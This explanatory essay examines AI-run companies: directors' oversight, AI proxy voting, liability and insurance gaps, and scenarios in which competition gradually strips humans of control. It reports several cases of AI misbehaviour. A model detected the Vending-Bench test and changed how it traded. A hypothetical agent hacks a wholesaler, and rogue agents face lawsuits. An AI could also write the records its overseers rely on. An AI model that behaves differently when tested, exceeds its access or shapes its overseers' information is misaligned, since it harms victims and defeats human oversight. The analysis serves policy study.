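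An AI manager could make such a case easier to prove, because it can keep a complete log of the information it received and when. Blue Bell's shareholder had to infer from the records that nobody had told the board about listeria. But if the AI also writes the board papers and minutes, the shareholder's evidence comes from the system under investigation. Minutes recording a thorough discussion of food safety every quarter would have defeated much of the Blue Bell complaint, whether or not the directors had understood the discussion.

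Investment funds can lack a financial reason to research their votes, a problem that predates AI. Suppose a fund owns 4% of a company and could raise the company's value by $1 million by spending $50,000 on research into how to vote. The fund's clients would gain only $40,000, less than the research cost, while other shareholders would get the remaining $960,000 without paying anything. Enriques and Zetzsche call this "rational reticence", and they expect technology to leave it largely unchanged unless the cost of informed voting becomes negligible.

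AI might now make the cost of researching shareholder votes negligible. If software could do the research for $500, a fund would have good reason to pay. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote, for American companies. Instead, an internal AI system called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. The managers can still overrule it, but with so many meetings they might come to approve its recommendations in batches.

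An AI voting adviser could improve on the proxy advisers because it can read every page of a company's report, and a fund can adapt it to what its own clients want. The danger is that the vending company's AI could test drafts of its annual report on the same commercial model that the funds use, and keep the wording that wins the most favourable recommendation. If many funds rely on one model, a single mistake in it could also affect most of the votes.

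If AI manages the company, writes its reports and recommends how the funds should vote, the main human check left inside the company is the board's power to replace the AI. Outside the company, portfolio managers can reject a recommendation, their clients can withdraw their money, and a judge can ask whether the directors tried to supervise. None of these people is likely to act unless something seems wrong, and they may all be reading accounts that an AI prepared. So the board's power is useful only if the directors get some facts from other sources. For example, an auditor could count the cash in the machines, or a driver could call a director after finding a refrigerator full of sandwiches that is warm.

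## Who pays when an AI-run company does harm?

Whether people or AI run the company, the company pays first, and when its money runs out, the people it injured usually bear the rest of the loss. But an AI-run company may have no managers for courts to punish. In an ordinary company, the threat of punishment gives managers a reason to be careful even when the company has little to lose.

### Damages, fines and prison

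A patient who falls ill after eating a contaminated sandwich from one of the vending company's machines can sue the company for negligence. The patient must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the illness. In many places the patient could also sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Regulators can fine the company, and prosecutors can charge both the company and the people who ran it. Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and paid more than $17 million in criminal penalties. Its former president pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

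Damages and fines reduce the value of shareholders' shares, so shareholders have a reason to want careful managers. Personal liability gives managers their own reason to be careful. Armour and Eidenmueller regard personal liability as a key way to stop companies from taking excessive risks at other people's expense, and it disappears when an algorithm runs the company.

### When no human made the decision

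An accountability gap exists when a company does serious harm and no person can legally be punished for it. It is easier to hold the company itself liable. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the leading American restatement of agency law treats a program as only an instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own bad advice. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly.

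California now bars defendants from blaming the AI itself. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that someone else shares responsibility, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* A former Federal Trade Commission official told a panel in Washington that lawyers are going after companies rather than their AI models (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

Criminal law fits less well because many crimes require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Suppose the vending company's AI breaks into a wholesaler's computer to read its price list. The log might show that the AI recognised it had no permission, but no person at the company intended the break-in or knew about it. Several law firms cited by The Indian Express say no court has considered how to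 determine intent in such a case. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon would probably lose a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents acted for human users, so the ruling settles little about software that acts alone.

Two American senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 to make intent less important. It would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would also face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know what an agent could do and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The rule for developers would matter more for AI-run companies. If no human runs the company, it is hard to say who "knowingly" operates the agent, but the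 developer's staff may well know that their model can hack.

The first lawsuits over rogue agents also target a developer, OpenAI. A non-profit group has sued the company under California's hacking law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has said it doesn't plan to sue. That is a problem for the White House, which prefers lawsuits to new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. That policy works only if victims sue and the defendant can pay.

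OpenAI is easy to find, but the person who launches an AI-run company may not be. LoPucki warned that even a founder who is found may be hard to convict. soniafpearson's essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* adds that the founder may have died, live beyond the reach of the courts, or be shielded by a shell company with no money. The agents' decisions can also be hard to trace, even without any attempt to hide them. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the researcher Jordi Weinstock imagines an agent that divides a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

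Weinstock and his colleagues compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Owners were responsible for their dangerous dogs, but wolves had no owners, so people killed them. A dangerous algorithmic entity would have no owner either, but it might have a bank account that a court could seize.

### A harmful business that pays its owner

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out decades ago that liability deters such a company only up to the value of the assets a court can take.

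Suppose the food distributor's self-driving vending subsidiary holds $1 million and earns $200,000 a year. Each year there is a 1% chance that the software will let a contaminated batch of sandwiches into the hospitals and cause $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so on average the business does $300,000 more harm than it earns. But the subsidiary can lose at most the $1 million it holds, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and the distributor's expected profit is $190,000 a year. An accident would also end the subsidiary's future profits, but the distributor could set up another subsidiary.

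The distributor also has little reason to pay for safety. A $100,000 testing programme that halved the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm each year but save the distributor only $5,000. A human manager might buy the tests anyway, but an AI instructed to maximise profit would do so only if its training led it to object.

The distributor could reduce its exposure further by dividing the chain into 300 companies with one machine each. Someone poisoned by a machine could then claim against only about $3,300 of assets. Armour and Eidenmueller expect owners of self-driving taxis to set up a separate company for each car in a similar way. Taxi owners have already tried this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab had run down a pedestrian. Its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and minimal insurance. The state's highest court held that this was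 not enough by itself to make the owner pay personally.

Courts sometimes make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Armour and Eidenmueller think the remedy suits abuses of the corporate form but not ordinary cases, where an honestly run company's algorithm goes wrong.

### Four ways to make the owner pay

Armour and Eidenmueller discuss strict liability, minimum capital, compulsory insurance and unlimited shareholder liability. The table applies each to the vending subsidiary and leaves out taxes, insurers' costs and anything the extra capital might earn elsewhere.

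| Rule | Owners' expected gain or loss per year | Payment to victims of a $50 million accident |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence only, and the company took reasonable care | +$200,000 | Nothing |
| Strict liability | +$190,000 | $1 million |
| Strict liability and $5 million of capital | +$150,000 | $5 million |
| Strict liability and full insurance | −$300,000 | $50 million |
| Strict liability and unlimited shareholder liability | −$300,000 | $50 million, if every shareholder pays |

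**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Armour and Eidenmueller see two advantages over negligence. Courts would not have to decide how much care an algorithm's owner should take, and a company would have to consider how often it does something dangerous, as well as how carefully. In this example, strict liability costs the distributor only $10,000 a year, which is too little to deter much. The usual objection is the opposite, that strict liability discourages innovation.

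Armour and Eidenmueller would impose liability on the company that uses the AI rather than on its supplier, because the user decides how to deploy the software and can prevent failures most cheaply. Their argument was more convincing in 2020 than it is now, because a company that rents a general-purpose model can restrict what the model does but knows very little about how the developer trained it. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms don't bind a poisoned patient, who could still try to sue the developer. The AI LEAD Act, another American bill, would make that easier by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

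**Minimum capital** would have to reach $20 million to change the distributor's decision, because only then would the owner's expected yearly loss (1% of $20 million) equal the business's yearly earnings. But a much safer company, with a 0.01% chance of the same accident, would also have to find $20 million, even though its expected harm is only $5,000 a year. Armour and Eidenmueller reject high minimums because they would keep new companies out. They add that a struggling company may have lost its capital before the accident happens.

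Their preferred remedy is compulsory insurance. Full cover would cost the subsidiary at least $500,000 a year, so it would have to close or become safer. A company with a 0.1% risk would pay about $50,000 and keep $150,000. Neither company would need to have $50 million in advance. But if the law required only $10 million of cover, the premium would be about $100,000, the harmful subsidiary would stay in business, and an accident would leave victims $39 million short.

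Insurers also have to estimate the risk correctly. If an insurer mistakes a 1% annual risk for 0.1% and charges $50,000, the harmful subsidiary survives and the insurer loses an average of $450,000 a year. The insurer would not discover the mistake from the subsidiary's record for a long time, since a company with a 1% risk has an accident about once a century. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would see around ten accidents a year and learn much faster, provided the accidents were independent. If all 1,000 rented the same model, one bad update could poison patients in hundreds of places in the same week. Earlier claims would then be a poor guide to the next year's.

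Insurance can also make the insured party less careful. Insurers usually respond by raising the premium after a claim, but soniafpearson points out that an AI agent might abandon the legal identity that carries its bad record. And a country could attract AI-run companies by not requiring insurance. Armour and Eidenmueller expect governments to compete this way, at least at first. A hospital could still protect its patients by refusing to rent space to an uninsured company, wherever it was registered.

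**Unlimited pro rata liability** would make shareholders pay any damages the company could not, in proportion to their ownership. After a $50 million accident, the subsidiary could pay $1 million, leaving a shortfall of $49 million. Someone who owned 10% would owe $4.9 million, and no more even if the other shareholders were bankrupt. That investor's share of the profits is $20,000 a year, but the expected loss, including the lost stake, is $50,000. A sensible investor would sell or insist on safer software.

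This would take away much of what makes limited liability attractive to small investors, and it could be expensive to enforce. If 100,000 people each owned a $10 stake, the victims would have to collect $490 from every one of them. Wealthier investors could hold their shares through companies with no other assets, and two LLCs that own each other have no human shareholder who could be made to pay. But the rule would work quite well against the food distributor, which is the subsidiary's only owner and is easy to find. This is a significant advantage, because self-driving subsidiaries seem likely to be more common than companies nobody owns.

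### What insurers will cover

American insurers have been preparing to cover less of the harm that AI does. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, published optional exclusions for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the new exclusions, and that there was no leading court case on how to interpret them.

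The broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk currently falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. Another broker, Marsh, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to use other insurers. This pressure may slow the spread of exclusions, but Marsh makes its money by finding cover for clients.

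An AI-run company's ordinary insurance policies might still not pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a British law firm's analysis, explains that professional liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the company, and that showing an agent went rogue is probably not enough. Policies also tend to exclude intentional harm. Stewarts argues that this exclusion should not apply to an AI's "deliberate" attack, because intent is a human state of mind. If courts agree, the same lack of intent that makes prosecution difficult would help the company claim on its insurance. That would make victims more likely to be paid, but it would remove some of the remaining deterrence.

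How much an insurer pays may also depend on whether a court counts the harm as one event or many. Suppose a company's agents damage the systems of 1,000 shops, at a cost of $20,000 each. The company's insurance policy has a limit of $10 million and makes the company pay the first $50,000 of every event. If the court treats the attack as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If the court treats it as 1,000 events, each loss is below $50,000 and the insurer pays nothing.

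Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a Cowbell policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, due in January 2027, that addresses losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. Insurers often price AI policies by testing the software in simulations, which requires companies to let an outsider examine their AI. This could be a real improvement on no inspection. But at least one model has identified the Vending-Bench simulation as a test and changed how it traded, so an insurer's tests may not show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

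The largest risks are far too big for this market to cover. Specialist insurers told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and one insurer's chief executive said that cover on that scale doesn't exist. Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses. The Washington panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a cap on their total liability. A cap may be needed before anyone will insure the losses below it. But like the vending subsidiary, developers would keep the profits from a risk while other people bore the losses above the cap, unless the government charged them for the protection or required them to make their systems safer.

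## Could competition between AI-run companies take control away from people?

Competition could take control away from people if companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and neither owners nor governments step in. Nobody has shown that this is happening. AI managers have needed human help in the public trials so far, so a company that removed all its people today would probably lose business. The worry is that human help may eventually only slow a company down. Courts are unlikely to force directors to hand decisions to AI, but pressure from competitors might. Boards could then keep the power to overrule their software but rarely use it for fear of losing business.

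### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a fictional story about AI taking over the management of companies. In the story, software first reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends profitable decisions. Managers then find it can direct their staff for them, and it eventually replaces some chief executives. Life improves at first, as goods get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their competitors' prices, and almost all of them either automate or close.

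The automated companies also come to prefer trading with one another, because it is faster. Suppose a bakery cancels the vending company's sandwich order at two in the morning, and the delivery vans leave at six. An automated bakery offers a replacement within seconds. Another bakery makes better sandwiches, but its sales manager doesn't read her messages until eight. The vending software would choose the automated bakery just to meet the deadline, even without any bias toward other software. After a few such nights, it might stop contacting the better bakery.

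In the story, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight join with factories that can build almost anything. Critch and Russell call this group a production web, and it can keep going without buying from anyone else. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. Nobody chose that mixture as a goal for the world economy. While the companies need human customers and workers, they have to offer people something in return, so pursuing it does little harm. Once they can supply one another, they no longer have that reason to look after people.

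By then the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run short. People depend on the companies for basic needs, so shutting them down would bring decades of hardship at best. Governments can't agree on when to do it.

In a more abstract version that Critch described in 2020, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. If such corporations also took over mining, oil drilling and forestry, they might sustain an economy without people, who would then have nothing to bargain with. The danger comes mainly from physical side effects. Machines can work underwater or on Mars, without the particular air, temperatures and food that people need. An economy run without regard for those needs could make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if no AI system had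 harm as a goal.

Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as evidence that automated systems can together cause harm that no one intended. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell also note that oil and tobacco companies resisted regulation for decades, although the people running them could have stopped.

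The closed loop is the least certain part of this scenario. It requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, including repairing one another, and we could have software that manages a company well without having such robots. The vending company could never be part of a fully closed loop, because its customers are people. But people could lose a lot of influence long before the loop closed, if companies accountable to them became a small part of the economy.

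### How fast supervised companies could lose ground

Suppose half the economy starts out in supervised companies, where people review the important decisions, and half in automated companies, where nobody does. Supervised companies grow 5% a year and automated companies grow 10%. After t years, the supervised share is 1.05^t ÷ (1.05^t + 1.10^t), which is about 20% after 30 years and 9% after 50. If automated companies grow 40% a year instead, the supervised share falls to about 5% in ten years.

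No company in this example fails or changes its policy. The supervised companies more than quadruple in size over 30 years, so their owners might be quite satisfied. But by the end, people no longer review decisions in most of the economy.

The growth rates are invented, and different assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Supervised growth | Automated growth | Supervised share after 30 years | After 50 years |
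|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Cheap oversight | 9% | 10% | 43% | 39% |
| A tax on automated companies | 5% | 7% | 36% | 28% |
| A rule that equalises growth after year 20 | 5% | 10%, then 5% | 28% | 28% |

Cheap oversight makes the biggest difference. A company might keep oversight cheap by having people review ten-year leases and changes to the software's goals, while letting the software set the price of water. In the last row, a rule introduced in year 20 stops the decline in supervised companies' share but doesn't restore what they have already lost.

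Human ownership could slow the automated companies too. If owners took out three percentage points of growth each year as dividends, the figures would match those in the row for the tax. More importantly, automated companies that still obeyed their owners would remain under human control, however large they became. An algorithmic entity with no owners could reinvest everything. But if such entities began with 1% of the economy and grew 10% a year while everything else grew 7%, they would have only about 4% after 50 years.

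Removing supervision might also make companies fail more often. If each automated company grew 10% a year but had a 1-in-22 chance of collapsing in any year, the group would grow by only 5% a year on average, and supervised companies growing at 5% would keep pace. But failures slow the growth of automated companies only when the companies bear the losses from their own mistakes. When limited liability means that other people bear those losses, a reckless company can keep growing.

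In practice, growth rates would not stay fixed for 50 years. Companies growing 40% a year would soon run short of electricity, land or customers. But supervised companies could also see their competitors' results and dismiss their own reviewers, which would make the change faster than the example suggests.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Competition can also lead companies to make choices they would all like to avoid. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of companies that replace workers with AI. The workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces sales across the market. The company laying off workers keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

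Suppose, using the model's illustrative values, that seven companies each pay $100 a day per job and that software can do the same work for $30, saving $70. A worker who is laid off recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits, so their income falls by $70 a day. Workers spend half their income on the seven companies' goods, so each layoff reduces the companies' combined sales by $35 a day. The company that laid off the worker loses a seventh of that, or $5.

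Suppose the cost of fitting the software to a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. Each company automates a job if this cost is less than $65, the $70 it saves minus the $5 it loses in sales, so it automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. Competing raises their profits by less than $2 a day for each original job, compared with about $6 if they cooperated. Workers' total income falls by about 45%, compared with about 25% under cooperation.

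In general, if s is the saving, ℓ the lost sales, N the number of companies and k the cost of automating the hardest job, each company automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. The share that would be best for the companies jointly is (s − ℓ)/k. The gap grows with the number of companies, because each bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and automate 35% of its jobs.

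Every company in the model can foresee the result, but automating 65% is still the most profitable choice for each one whatever the others do. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would change that choice, though a basic income would support the workers. Retraining would narrow the gap. A tax of $30 a day on each automated job would close it by charging each company for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

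Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present excessive automation as a weakness in competitive markets that AI could expose, and they accept that layoffs so far may be too few to show it. Their basic model has one market and one period, and assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the companies' goods. If owners spend more on those goods, the excess automation shrinks. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, companies would instead automate too little.

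The model covers job losses but not loss of control. Human owners choose how many workers to replace, and the software does what the owners want. The $30 tax could save many jobs while leaving software in charge of every important decision. A company could also automate most of its warehouse work and keep people in charge of its plans. The companies in the model suffer because they still need human customers. Companies in a closed production web would not need them, so lost wages would give those companies no reason to limit automation.

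The model is still relevant to control because oversight may present a similar problem. A company that stops reviewing its software's decisions keeps all the money it saves, while the public bears part of the risk. But the losses from weaker oversight are much harder to estimate than lost sales, so the model's figures don't apply to them.

### When the economy, the state and culture stop needing people

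*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of people's influence over large institutions comes from being needed. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence institutions without trying, because an economy that depends on human workers and customers has to keep them alive and reasonably capable.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would receive far less money through wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and may even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy, like the owners of the supervised companies in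 the growth example. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities. For example, the manufacturer of the vending company's refrigerators might stop making refrigerators for food because data centres pay more for cooling equipment.

States also depend on people, because they collect taxes from workers and rely on officials, police and soldiers who can refuse an order. A government that could tax AI companies and use automated police would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil states, which can fund themselves with oil revenue and buy the loyalty of important groups.

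*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, takes the comparison further, claiming that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their people can live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. The strength of a country's institutions when AI arrives may matter too.

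The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it spread mostly through people.

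The economy, the state and culture may not keep one another in check. If voters made the state tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, people would depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. Solving the economic problem could therefore make the political one worse. Companies can also use their money to influence the people who are supposed to restrain them, as tobacco companies did with politicians and public opinion.

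This is a plausible account of how several safeguards could weaken together, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who gave a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth and die out as a result. That is one researcher's judgement about a long chain of events, most of which have not begun.

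### Whether people could take control back

Dependence on AI would matter much less if people could end it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how ending it might become impossible through decisions that each seem sensible. Companies first use AI to write emails, then to run projects and departments, and later to manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Each step makes business faster, so keeping up requires more AI. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take over, and switching off the AI would be like switching off the electricity grid.

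Armies might face the same pressure, since a government that removed AI from its defences would be vulnerable to any rival that kept it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the whole process an erosion of control.

People can depend on a system without losing control of it. Nobody can switch off the electricity grid without terrible consequences, for example, but people still decide who runs it, what it charges and which power stations to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence, temporary delegation and even an interruption of control don't meet that definition.

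On that definition, the vending company's directors have not lost control for good if they can't run 300 machines by hand tomorrow, because they could hire managers and take back ten sites a month. Their position would be much worse if there were no managers to hire and the wholesalers accepted orders only from software. The company could guard against this by having people run a few machines all the time to preserve their skills, which would cost little, though a competitor might still save money by not doing so.

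### If people own the companies

The most obvious objection is that companies have owners. If software makes the vending chain ten times as profitable, the food distributor that owns it becomes richer and can still replace the software. The blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that states may care less about citizens whose labour has lost its value, and that power could then concentrate among a few investors, executives and officials. But it argues there is little reason to think these leaders would lose power too, unless their AI systems had goals of their own.

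One reply is that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting in a strong position. The example shows that owners of old assets can lose power quickly, but the entrepreneurs were people too, so it doesn't show that owners as a whole would lose power to the things they own.

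Shareholders could also find it harder to control the companies they own. A shareholder can vote but may not understand a company whose software changes its plans every hour. An owner who did understand it could still insist on slower decisions, but the company might lose customers as a result.

Even secure ownership would leave most people with very little influence if a few people held most of the shares. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined 2030 in which robots do almost all valuable work and trade largely with one another. In this scenario, only a tiny fraction of humans still matter to the economy, because they own robots in countries that allow robot ownership.

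The objection therefore refutes the claim that competition alone would take control away from everyone, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. Giving every citizen shares would help with income, but small shareholders already leave most decisions to others, so citizens would also need a practical way to use their votes.

### If customers and governments set the terms

Companies also have to satisfy customers and obey the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run, considers the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It responds mainly that people could still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and adds that an owner could withdraw a company's assets and close it.

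A large customer can insist on human control. A hospital could refuse to rent space to the vending company unless a named person could stop the machines within an hour. Every vending company would face the same condition, so none would lose the contract to a less careful rival. Customers have much less influence over companies they never deal with. The hospital can't easily tell whether the firm that supplies steel to the refrigerator factory has any human managers, and whether it does may never affect prices in the vending machines.

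Governments can regulate those suppliers, but the companies can lobby against the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect this lobbying to increase as the profits at stake grow. They also warn that a country that limited AI on its own might fall behind. If two economies of equal size grew at 5% and 10% a year, the slower one would have about 20% of their combined output after 30 years.

That country's citizens would still be in charge at home and more than four times as rich as at the start. Whether this would be a failure depends on how much the country needs to keep up with others to stay safe and influential. Keeping up would matter a great deal for defence and much less for vending machines.

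### If loyal AI systems warned their owners

AI systems that truly served their owners might warn them that they were losing control. A commenter in the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* hopes for AI that accepts correction and works as an extension of its user, much as artificial legs let someone walk without being carried. The commenter admits that this is a concept and far from a technical plan. Another participant says that Kulveit and colleagues don't think such AI would solve the problem.

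Such warnings would help an owner who hadn't noticed the danger. For example, the vending software could report that no remaining employee can negotiate with a wholesaler, and the directors could then hire someone who can.

Companies might not act on a warning about losing human control, even if they believed it. "The AI Layoff Trap" describes companies that all understand what they are doing to the market, yet each still lays off too many workers. The warning could fail for the same reason, because a company that acted on it would bear the full cost of retraining managers, while much of the benefit would go to everyone else.

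It also matters whom the AI serves, since most of the systems involved would work for companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if each system did exactly what its operator asked. For example, the vending company's software could be doing its job when it shows the directors how to defeat a new safety rule. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, which might make the contest fairer. Patients and drivers would need delegates about as capable as the company's software, and someone would have to pay for them.

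### If companies or countries agreed to hold back

Companies could agree to keep people in charge, but any one could gain by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out what happens when only some companies cooperate to limit layoffs. If five of the seven companies in the earlier example formed a group, each would automate 45% of its jobs, while the two outside the group would still automate 65%. Members would also be tempted to leave, and they can't easily check what another company has automated. Changes in oversight would be even harder to detect, because a company can keep its managers but stop listening to them.

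A law can do better because it applies to every competitor at once. American regulators responded to the flash crash with automatic pauses in trading in individual shares when prices move too sharply. A trading company that paused alone would have lost money to the others, but nobody gains an advantage when they all have to stop. Governments could require similar pauses in automated purchasing or lending, or require human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse. Critch and Russell compare this with food safety rules, which protect people from amounts of lead too small for any customer to notice.

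Countries have sometimes cooperated too. In 1987 they agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. If an agreement on AI-run companies took equally long, supervised companies would still have about 34% of the economy in the original growth example. If automated companies grew 40% a year instead, that share would be less than 2%, and the industry opposing the agreement would be enormous.

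Governments would therefore need to notice the change early. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Both would be hard to measure where directors approve decisions in batches. An inspector could learn more by asking how often directors had rejected the software's advice in the past year, and what happened when they did.

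## Does leaving AI development to corporations speed up the loss of human control?

Leaving AI development to corporations probably speeds up the loss of human control, although several AI companies slowed down in 2026 when racing ahead would have been more profitable in the short run. The argument is that profit and rivalry lead frontier developers to build capable models sooner, test them less and hand more of the work to AI than they would otherwise. Any of these could bring forward the point when people can no longer direct or stop the systems.

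It is hard to know how AI development would have gone without corporate control. A developer with no investors or competitors might still hurry because its researchers are curious or want to cure diseases, so speed alone is weak evidence that corporate control hastens the loss of human control. A company that drops a precaution because a rival might overtake it is better evidence. If a company keeps an expensive precaution when nobody is forcing it to, that counts against the claim.

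Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made an early version of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They described a corporate race in which developers that take time over safety lose ground to those that don't. One precedent they cited was the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford rushed to market in the 1970s with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision.

### A race in which safety costs speed

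A decade earlier, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had turned the idea into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

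A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both begin at 90% safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the better chance of winning adds 0.009 to its expected payoff. The extra point of risk in the half of cases where it wins anyway subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

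The teams stop cutting safety at 50%, where the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%. With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
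|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

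More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether they need to gamble. Once everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes large risks when its lead is narrow. AI companies publish test scores with most new models, so they know a lot about how close their rivals are. The model implies that this is dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements between teams harder to reach.

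### What the result depends on

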